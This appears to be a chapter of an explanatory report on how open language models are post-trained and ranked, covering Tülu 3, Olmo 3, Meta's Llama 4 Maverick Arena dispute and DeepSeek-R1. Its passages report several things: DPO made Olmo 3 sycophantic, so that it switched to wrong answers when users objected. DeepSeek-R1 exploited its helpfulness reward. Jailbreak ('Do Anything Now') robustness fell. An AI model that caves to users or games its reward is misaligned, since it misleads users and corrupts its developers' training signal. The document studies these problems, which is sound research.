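RLVR mostly improved scores on the tasks it trained on. It added 3.3 points on GSM8K at 8B and nothing at 70B, where the score was already 93.5. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse elsewhere, so the team didn't choose them. At 405B, DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR on MATH problems alone raised it to 67.3. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the reward from the checking program, which made the results noisier and worse.

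The choice of SFT run mattered almost as much as DPO. Three 70B SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had average scores from 70.0 to 72.6, a range of 2.6 points. DPO added 3.6 points to the best of them.

The safety score fell at both sizes. On a test of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, the 8B model's score dropped from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. This may be partly because GPT-4o's four rating criteria included helpfulness but not harmlessness. Over the same stages, the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 90.4 to 93.3. Llama 2-Chat's preference stage, by contrast, had pushed the model towards refusing too much.

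### PPO against DPO

The team compared algorithms on an early SFT version that averaged 55.7, with UltraFeedback as the training data.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting point, but it also had the most attempts, and its worst result was the lowest in the table. The gap between its best and worst settings is larger than the gap between any two of the four algorithms' best results. A team that had tried only one or two settings could easily have concluded that preference training doesn't help.

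Later in the project, the team compared PPO and DPO again, using the same prompts and training PPO's reward model on the same preference data. PPO's best average score was slightly below DPO's, and it needed about 28 hours on two servers, whereas DPO needed about 4 hours on one. Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and they accept that more tuning might have put PPO ahead. NVIDIA's results with Nemotron, where online reinforcement learning far outscored DPO on Arena-Hard, are a reason to take that possibility seriously. But a small team could run about 14 DPO experiments in the server time of one PPO run, which is a strong argument for DPO.

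An online version of DPO did no better. The model wrote two new answers to each mathematics problem, a reward model picked one, and DPO trained on the pair. The GSM8K score barely changed and the MATH score fell. The team didn't explore this method much, so the result is only weak evidence against using fresh data.

The choice of AI judge made little difference. With five different judges labelling the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest average, 0.1 points above those of the open model Llama 3.1 405B. Using more prompts helped, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining answers to the same prompts left the average about the same.

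### AI labels and human labels in public votes

The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 models that Meta used for its chat models, but only Meta bought human preference data. The table gives Arena ratings for both sets of models as of 18 November 2026. Its last column converts the difference in their AlpacaEval 2 scores, which Lambert and colleagues measured, into Arena points.

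| Size | Tülu 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3's lead on Arena | Lead implied by AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1,286 ± 10 | 1,293 ± 4 | −7 | About 120 |
| 8B | 1,221 ± 11 | 1,211 ± 4 | 10 | About 90 |

If the errors are independent, the two leads have margins of error of about 11 and 12 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Tülu 3 should win 49% of votes at 70B and 51% at the smaller size. The votes are consistent with Meta's recipe being up to 18 points better at 70B, but they rule out a large advantage.

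This comparison is between whole recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference labels. GPT-4o and other commercial models wrote many of Tülu 3's SFT answers, so Tülu 3 received human preferences indirectly, as Vicuna did. Still, the ratings show that a team with access to such models could match Meta's standing with voters at both model sizes without buying any human comparisons.

As with Nemotron, an AI judge put Tülu 3 70B well ahead of Meta's model, by 49.8% to 33.4%, but the public saw no difference between them.

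### What Tülu 3 cost

The final training runs were cheap. These are the chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 that follow from the numbers of chips and hours in the report:

| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |
| Total | 792 | 7,296 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the whole 70B sequence costs about $14,600, of which DPO is a sixth. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the project cost over $1 million. Most of that must have gone on things the table leaves out, such as salaries, data generation, the 405B model and the many failed experiments.

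At Lambert's price of $5 to $20 each, human labels for the 70B model's 334,302 pairs would have cost between $1.7 million and $6.7 million.

### Delta learning

Olmo 3 includes Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. SFT for the Think models used about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning came mainly from two strong open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

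At that point, Ettinger and colleagues found that continuing SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model from Alibaba, made Olmo 3 worse. The same kind of answers proved useful in delta learning, a method that members of the team had helped develop earlier in 2025. For each prompt, the team labels the answer from Qwen3 32B as preferred and the answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters, as rejected. No judge compares the two answers, so the method relies on the stronger model's answer being better most of the time.

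A comparison of the two training updates helps to explain why this can work. Here ∇ log π_θ(y|x) stands for the change to the weights that would make an answer more probable:

`SFT:  ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x)`

`DPO:  ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)`

Suppose the prompt asks for 15% of 80. Both Qwen models restate the question and set out the steps, but the small one gets 14 instead of 12. SFT teaches Olmo 3 everything in the strong answer, including restating the question and any mannerism that suits Qwen better than Olmo. In the DPO update, whatever the two answers share roughly cancels, leaving mostly the correct arithmetic. (The update also has the weight σ(−margin), which affects its size but not its direction.) The winning answer doesn't have to be better than what Olmo 3 would write itself, as long as it is better than the losing one in a way that matters.

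Zephyr's developers had seen a similar pattern in 2023. More SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers lowered the model's scores, while DPO on pairs containing those answers raised them. Olmo 3 is also a counterexample to the idea that AI feedback helps only when the SFT teacher was weak, which came from the 2024 study that swapped SFT teachers.

The method also had a practical motivation, because UltraFeedback's approach needs a varied pool of models and few open models at the time showed their reasoning. The final set for the Think models had 200,000 prompts. The team tuned its size because stopping early turned out to be important.

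### Olmo 3 Think after each stage

The third stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers where they could, and an AI judge scored the rest. After the first release, the team extended the 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps and published the result as Olmo 3.1. In the table, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact constraints, as IFEval does.

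| Test, 32B Think model | SFT | DPO | RL (3.0) | Longer RL (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
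| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Across the 17 tests in the report, DPO added an average of 2.0 points, the first period of reinforcement learning added 1.7, and the longer run added another 2.9. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for 28% of DPO's gain, about half the share it had for Tülu 3 70B. More of the gain was in reasoning and code, which the team had intended when it chose preference pairs that differ in reasoning quality.

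On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then erased the entire gain. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when they repeated the AlpacaEval test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who wanted the best AlpacaEval score would have stopped after DPO and missed the gains from reinforcement learning of 7 points on AIME and 34 on IFBench.

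By contrast, DPO lowered both instruction-following scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting points. The 7B model's IFEval score followed the same pattern, falling from 77.9 to 75.9 and then rising to 88.2. Its AlpacaEval score rose at both stages, from 43.9 to 50.6 with DPO and then to 52.1 with reinforcement learning. That model had no extended run, so its training may have ended before its AlpacaEval score began to decline.

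Reinforcement learning brought larger improvements when it followed DPO than when it came straight after SFT. Subtracting one column from the next therefore misses part of the preference stage's value, which appears only in the final model. The effect was milder in Tülu 3, where RLVR reached the same success rate on the training problems from either the SFT or the DPO model, but starting from the stronger DPO model usually led to better scores on new problems.

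### Shorter answers from Olmo 3 Instruct

The Instruct models are for ordinary chat and for calling outside tools, where long answers make the user wait. Their preference data combined about 125,000 pairs from delta learning with another 125,000 from a more usual process, in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. The two kinds of pairs complemented each other. The team also added 10,000 pairs with multi-turn conversations.

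Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data to encourage concise answers and avoid the growth in length seen with Nemotron. They report that later reinforcement learning improved the models while keeping their answers concise. Style control and length-controlled benchmarks correct scores for length after training, whereas adjusting the preference data addresses length during training, so users also get shorter answers.

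### Nine days out of 56

Ettinger and colleagues give the cost of the 32B Think model in elapsed time as well as money. From the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model, about 56 days passed on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining in all its phases took 47 days. The remaining nine went to post-training:

- SFT took about two days, including 36 hours in which four runs with different learning rates used 256 chips each.
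- DPO needed only about 18 hours for all its learning rates, with 64 chips per run, but faults in the cluster stretched it over several days.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to instability.

Post-training therefore took 16% of the time, although not all the chips were busy throughout. For InstructGPT, SFT and PPO together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. The extra training for Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price.

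These figures exclude most of the research, because the team developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. During that work, testing took 10% to 20% of the computing, because a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens for each test question. DPO again needed the least computing of the three stages. Reinforcement learning needs a growing amount, and it was still improving the model when the team ran out of computing.

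### Sycophancy after DPO

Delta learning rewards every consistent difference between the strong model and the weak one, including unintended differences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found one such difference, sycophantic agreement, in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, then objected with one of eleven replies, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement.

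The SFT model gave in 12% of the time. After DPO the rate was 32%, and it stayed about there through reinforcement learning.

The training data contain no obvious lesson of this kind. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 involve a user correcting a fact. In those, the user typically wants the model to add or update something it had missed, and both answers comply. So the researchers looked at the models that had written the pairs. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is

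`r(x, y) = log( p_strong(y|x) / p_weak(y|x) )`

DPO rewards an answer for being typical of the strong model and untypical of the weak one, whatever the reason. A tendency to give in can slightly affect thousands of answers that look harmless, and DPO adds up these small effects.

To test this, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on different sets of pairs.

| Preference data for Olmo 3 7B | Rate of giving in |
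|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12% |
| Full set (released DPO model) | 32% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| Delta-learning pairs with winners and losers swapped | 0.6% |

The strongest evidence is that swapping the labels, while keeping the same prompts and answers, made the model far less sycophantic than it was after SFT. Swapping is not a remedy, because it would presumably also teach the model to reason like a very small one. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy that the full set did. Across 15 further models trained on pairs from various teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

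The problem also occurs with six related methods, including SimPO, which led to rates at least as high as DPO's. SFT on the winning answers alone caused less than half of DPO's increase. Delta learning uses the contrast between winning and losing answers to extract more from the winning answer than imitation can, but this also extracts more of that answer's faults.

Filtering hardly changed the rate, even when the researchers removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples using a method that had worked against other unwanted behaviours. Choosing different teachers looks more promising. The released Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs came from many models and a GPT-4o judge, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced its answers with delta-learning pairs from the two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled. Having a judge choose among many models costs more than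 assuming the bigger model is right, but it makes the result less dependent on any one model.

None of the benchmark scores above would have revealed this. They ask a question once and never object to the answer.

### Guessing learned from SFT

Some faults in a finished chat model come from outside the preference stage. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stick to What You Know* that SFT teaches models to guess. If an example answer contains facts that the pretrained model never learned, training on it rewards the model for confidently stating details it doesn't know.

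When asked for biographies of 500 people, the pretrained Qwen3 4B fine-tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data declined once, and Wikipedia supported only 34% of the claims in its answers. Alibaba's own chat version of the same model declined 243 times, and Wikipedia supported 61% of its claims.

The researchers then took a smaller SFT dataset of 3,468 conversations and removed the claims that the pretrained model could not reliably recall when questioned. Compared with training on the original data, training on the edited data raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56%, but the total number of supported claims fell from about 5,100 to about 2,600. Refusals rose from 4 to 252. The researchers also report fewer factual errors with this kind of training on Olmo 3 7B.

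## Llama 4 Maverick and training for the leaderboard

The Allen Institute published its weights after every stage, so people could download the same models they tested. But when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Arena's visitors voted on a special chat version that Meta did not release. The released model ranked 30 places lower.

### From second place to thirty-second

Meta announced Maverick on Saturday, 5 April. It is an open model with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for any one token. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributing it to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

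Users soon noticed that the downloadable Maverick answered differently from the version on Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. The Arena version wrote expressive answers full of emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and the released one did not. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and described the released model as "quite smart", with a reasonable tone.

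Arena then collected votes on the released weights. They ranked 32nd by 11 April, according to a user's post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Arena's style control would not have exposed the difference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth place, with 1,307 points, when Arena adjusted for length and formatting. The original style control did not measure emojis or emotional tone, so a model that voters liked for its manner could keep much of its advantage.

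In Arena's ratings of 18 November 2026, the released Maverick has 1,327 ± 4 points, based on 39,386 votes. Four days later it ranked 260th of 427 models. It is 9 points behind the full-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released nine months earlier, and 9 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. Meta had described Maverick as comparable to the new DeepSeek-V3 in reasoning and coding. Arena's visitors, who also ask about many other subjects, rate that version of DeepSeek-V3 68 points higher, so it should win 60% of votes between the two.

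### Statements and a later admission

Meta had labelled the Arena entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge this was a chat-optimised version, one of several it was testing. The article adds that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models.

Arena responded on 8 April in a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for the public to inspect and promised to revise its rules.

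A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, Neowin reported at the time. But in January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

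Meta said in its announcement that it trained the Llama 4 models with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning on harder prompts, then light DPO to fix remaining problems with answer quality. It kept SFT and DPO light because heavier use had restricted the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. But Meta gave no separate recipe for the experimental version, so the 30 places can't be credited to any one stage. Arena's description suggests that Meta added or changed preference training to appeal to Arena's voters.

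### Publishing the best of many scores

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, made a broader criticism. Cohere competes on Arena, so it has a stake in the rankings. The team examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models. To find unreleased models, it also collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models can answer wrongly, so the resulting counts are estimates.

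The team found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 launch, plus 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Arena reported each private result only to the developer, who could then decide which version to release.

Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests three identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300. Chance errors of −8, +3 and +11 give them measured ratings of 1,292, 1,303 and 1,311. None of the three tests is biased, but a developer who publishes only the best result gains 11 points. For identical copies,

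`published rating = true rating + largest of the N errors`

The largest of several errors is usually positive, even though each error averages zero. The table gives the average size of the largest error, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation, margin of error ±20 | Average inflation, margin of error ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
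| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 23 | 11 |

Real versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each test has a margin of ±20, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 9 come from luck.

Cohere tested the effect on Arena. It submitted two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap is well within the margin of error, as expected for identical models, and the 38-point gap is only just outside it. A developer who could choose which score to publish would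 have gained several places in both cases.

The paper's simulation is less convincing. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in the paper's summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. The result depends heavily on how much the simulated versions differ, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the real ones do.

### Who receives the prompts and votes

A developer who wants to use preference training to raise a model's Arena ranking needs to know what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they prefer. With enough votes, the developer can train a reward model and use it to train the chat model to give answers preferred by the public that will later rank it.

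Access to this material was very uneven between January 2024 and early 2025. These are the paper's estimates, based on how many battles each developer's models took part in:

| Group | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models | 61.4% |
| 83 models with open weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open models | 8.9% |

Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute. Testing more private versions also gave developers more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

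Open models had a further disadvantage. A company that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer may have to rely on public data or request a sample of up to 20% of the model's battles.

Meta had plenty of access to the data even though it published open models, so publishing weights did not by itself put a developer at a disadvantage. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined.

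Recent prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including close paraphrases, the figure was 9%.

### Training on Arena data

To measure how much Arena data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction, multilingual, mathematics and coding examples. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, so only the mixture changed.

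GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which also come from Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's often-quoted 112% relative gain. The model's knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve, so the extra training on Arena data mainly made it better at prompts like Arena's.

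This training was SFT, not preference training, and no people voted on the results. The gain would be about 204 points on Arena's scale. Athene and Nemotron gained even more on Arena-Hard but little in public votes, so the 112% gain is a poor predictor of how much a model's Arena score would rise.

### Ratings of retired models

Arena also retires older models from its battles. The researchers found that it had retired 205 of 243 models, though its public list of retired models named only 47. It had retired 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open models and 80% of closed models. The difference is modest because few models of any kind remained active.

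Retiring models can distort ratings because visitors' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian doesn't benefit from that shift, because its votes date from when fewer people wrote in Russian.

The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B usually beat model D on the first kind of task but usually lost to it on the second. When they removed D before the second kind became common, the final order of all four models changed. The ratings of Vicuna, Zephyr and other early open models have this weakness because they depend on votes from earlier users.

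### Arena's reply

The company answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Open models receive only 8.8% of the data | The figure leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma; the right one is 40.9% |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove it |
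| Identical models receive different scores | The scores agree within their margins of error |
| Large companies get special treatment | Any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows; Cohere tested nine in early 2025 |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | The rules have been public since March 2024 |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | That result is for Arena-Hard, which has an AI judge and no human votes |
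| Arena shows some companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience |

The paper's and LMArena's figures for open models are closer than they look. The paper counts open-weight models (29.7%) separately from fully open models (8.9%), whose developers publish more than the weights. Together these make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

LMArena's estimate of 11 points matches the result of the simple calculation above for 50 identical copies at a margin of ±10. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the paper's simulation mixed this kind of luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. The objection is sound for the rating, since an 11-point lead is worth only 52% of the votes. But a lead of that size can still change a model's rank,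 because nine points separated fifth place from twelfth on Arena's board of 22 November 2026.

New votes reduce the inflation gradually. If a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus from luck, 2,000 new votes would reduce the bonus to about 7 points, provided the old votes still count.

LMArena's answer to the charge of special treatment is weaker. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But they didn't mention testing many versions of one model and releasing the best, so a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity. At least four of Cohere's nine tests were for the study, and Cohere had tested nothing privately before the study.

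The company also defended early testing in principle, telling The Decoder that it is "a positive thing" if it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Many users would agree if they could use the resulting model. The experimental Maverick had suited those preferences well, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

Arena has changed its rules several times, and a launch like Maverick's would now break them.

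| Version of the rules | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| March 2024, updated in May | Only models that outsiders can use appear on the board; developers can receive up to 20% of the votes from private tests |
| May 2025 | Every developer may test several versions; a score is provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than 10 in parallel; Arena will list retired models publicly |
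| April 2026 | A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model; Arena removes the model if the two differ |
| October 2026 | The same requirement remains, and the model must be available to the general public worldwide |

The May 2025 version (LMArena, 2025) also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July, though not all the conversations. In Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any score that includes votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary, regardless of how many versions the developer tested. At least 20% of battles must now be between publicly available models.

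Arena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The October 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions before a release. Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. The rules no longer mention the 20% limit.

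Developers can also buy feedback from Arena, which launched a paid evaluation service in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the service includes samples of the underlying data so that customers can check the results. By June 2026 the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Developers who can't afford the service have to rely mainly on the data Arena releases publicly.

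### Reading an open model's rank

A rank helps someone choose an open model only if the ranked version is the one they can download. For a new model, that means checking the exact version name and whether Arena still marks the score as preliminary.

Even for the right version, a high rank doesn't mean the model is better at everything. A developer can use the preference stage to teach a model what Arena's visitors like, and Cohere's experiment suggests that such training may leave other abilities unchanged. Comparing the rank with results on mathematics, coding and factual questions helps show how broad an improvement is.

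A lower rank may partly reflect a developer's limited access to prompts and votes. Nobody has measured this effect using public votes, but Frick and colleagues' best gain of 38 points, from training mostly on Arena prompts, gives some idea of how much well-targeted preference training can help.

The Allen Institute matched Meta's ratings with Tülu 3, even though the institute had access to less than 1% of Arena's data.

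## DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and the open models that lead in 2026

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached the top of Arena ten weeks before Meta launched Maverick. DeepSeek built it mainly with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, as the Allen Institute had done on a smaller scale for Tülu 3, and used preference judgements only near the end. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for every version along the way. According to its supplement, R1 shared first place on Arena with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, with style control on.

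### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. The team first skipped SFT altogether. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards within each group of answers:

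`advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group`

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Like the REINFORCE method that NVIDIA used for Nemotron, GRPO doesn't need PPO's second network.

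After 10,400 steps, the result, R1-Zero, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained model and trained these versions:

- **Dev1:** SFT on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural style.
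- **Dev2:** Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- **Dev3:** A fresh round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples sampled after Dev2's training, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
- **R1:** Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Preference rewards and general prompts entered in the last 400.

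The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read. A simple rule can encode some human preferences without preference pairs.

### Where the preference rewards entered

DeepSeek used AI feedback for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared two answers to the same prompt four times, with their order chosen at random each time. The team averaged the four judgements and kept a pair only if the answers' scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

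A separate safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the whole output, including the reasoning, because harmful material could appear there too. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards for so few steps because the model learned to exploit them. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces fell. A program that checks math answers is much harder to exploit, so DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for thousands of steps.

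### What each stage added to R1

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
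| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero and Dev3 were equally good at competition mathematics, but R1-Zero won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while Dev3 won 62.1%. Skill at checkable problems did not by itself produce a good chat score. Training on a few thousand rewritten examples gave Dev1 double R1-Zero's AlpacaEval score, although Dev1 was much worse at AIME.

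DeepSeek-R1's last training stage raised its AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and its Arena-Hard score by 16.7, while its AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench scores each rose by less than 2. Its Codeforces rating rose by 283, so LiveCodeBench understates the improvement in coding.

These gains were measured across all 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues give no scores from just before the preference rewards were added. During the earlier reinforcement learning between Dev1 and Dev2, when the rewards covered only checkable problems and language, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Most of the final jump in chat scores therefore probably came from the last 400 steps, though those steps also introduced general prompts that the model had not been trained on before.

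R1's Arena-Hard score needs particular caution because the model trained on preferences produced in much the same way as the benchmark's scores. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using instructions in Arena-Hard's format, which were to write its own answer first, compare both answers with it, and then choose one of five verdicts. The benchmark's judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena's scale, the rise from 75.6% to 92.3% would be about 235 points. Athene made a similar gain on Arena-Hard but rose only 30 points in public votes.

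DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, allows a rough check because it comes from the same pretrained model as R1 and had its own SFT and reinforcement learning. Its Arena-Hard score of 85.5% puts it about 120 rating points behind R1. In Arena's ratings of 18 November 2026, the gap is 40 points, with R1 at 1,398 ± 5 and the original V3 at 1,358 ± 5. R1 should therefore win 56% of votes between the two, and that advantage includes everything it gained from learning to reason at length.

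### The price of R1's training

All of R1's training was cheap compared with human preference data. At $2 per chip-hour, the supplement lists costs of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for the SFT data and $82,000 for R1 itself, which includes the 400 steps with preference rewards. Lambert estimated that the human comparisons alone for Llama 2-Chat cost $8 million.

The $294,000 total excludes the cost of the pretrained model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. R1's extra training therefore made up roughly 5% of the combined sum. The figures also exclude salaries, although DeepSeek used human annotators to rewrite and check reasoning examples.

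### Qwen3 after each stage

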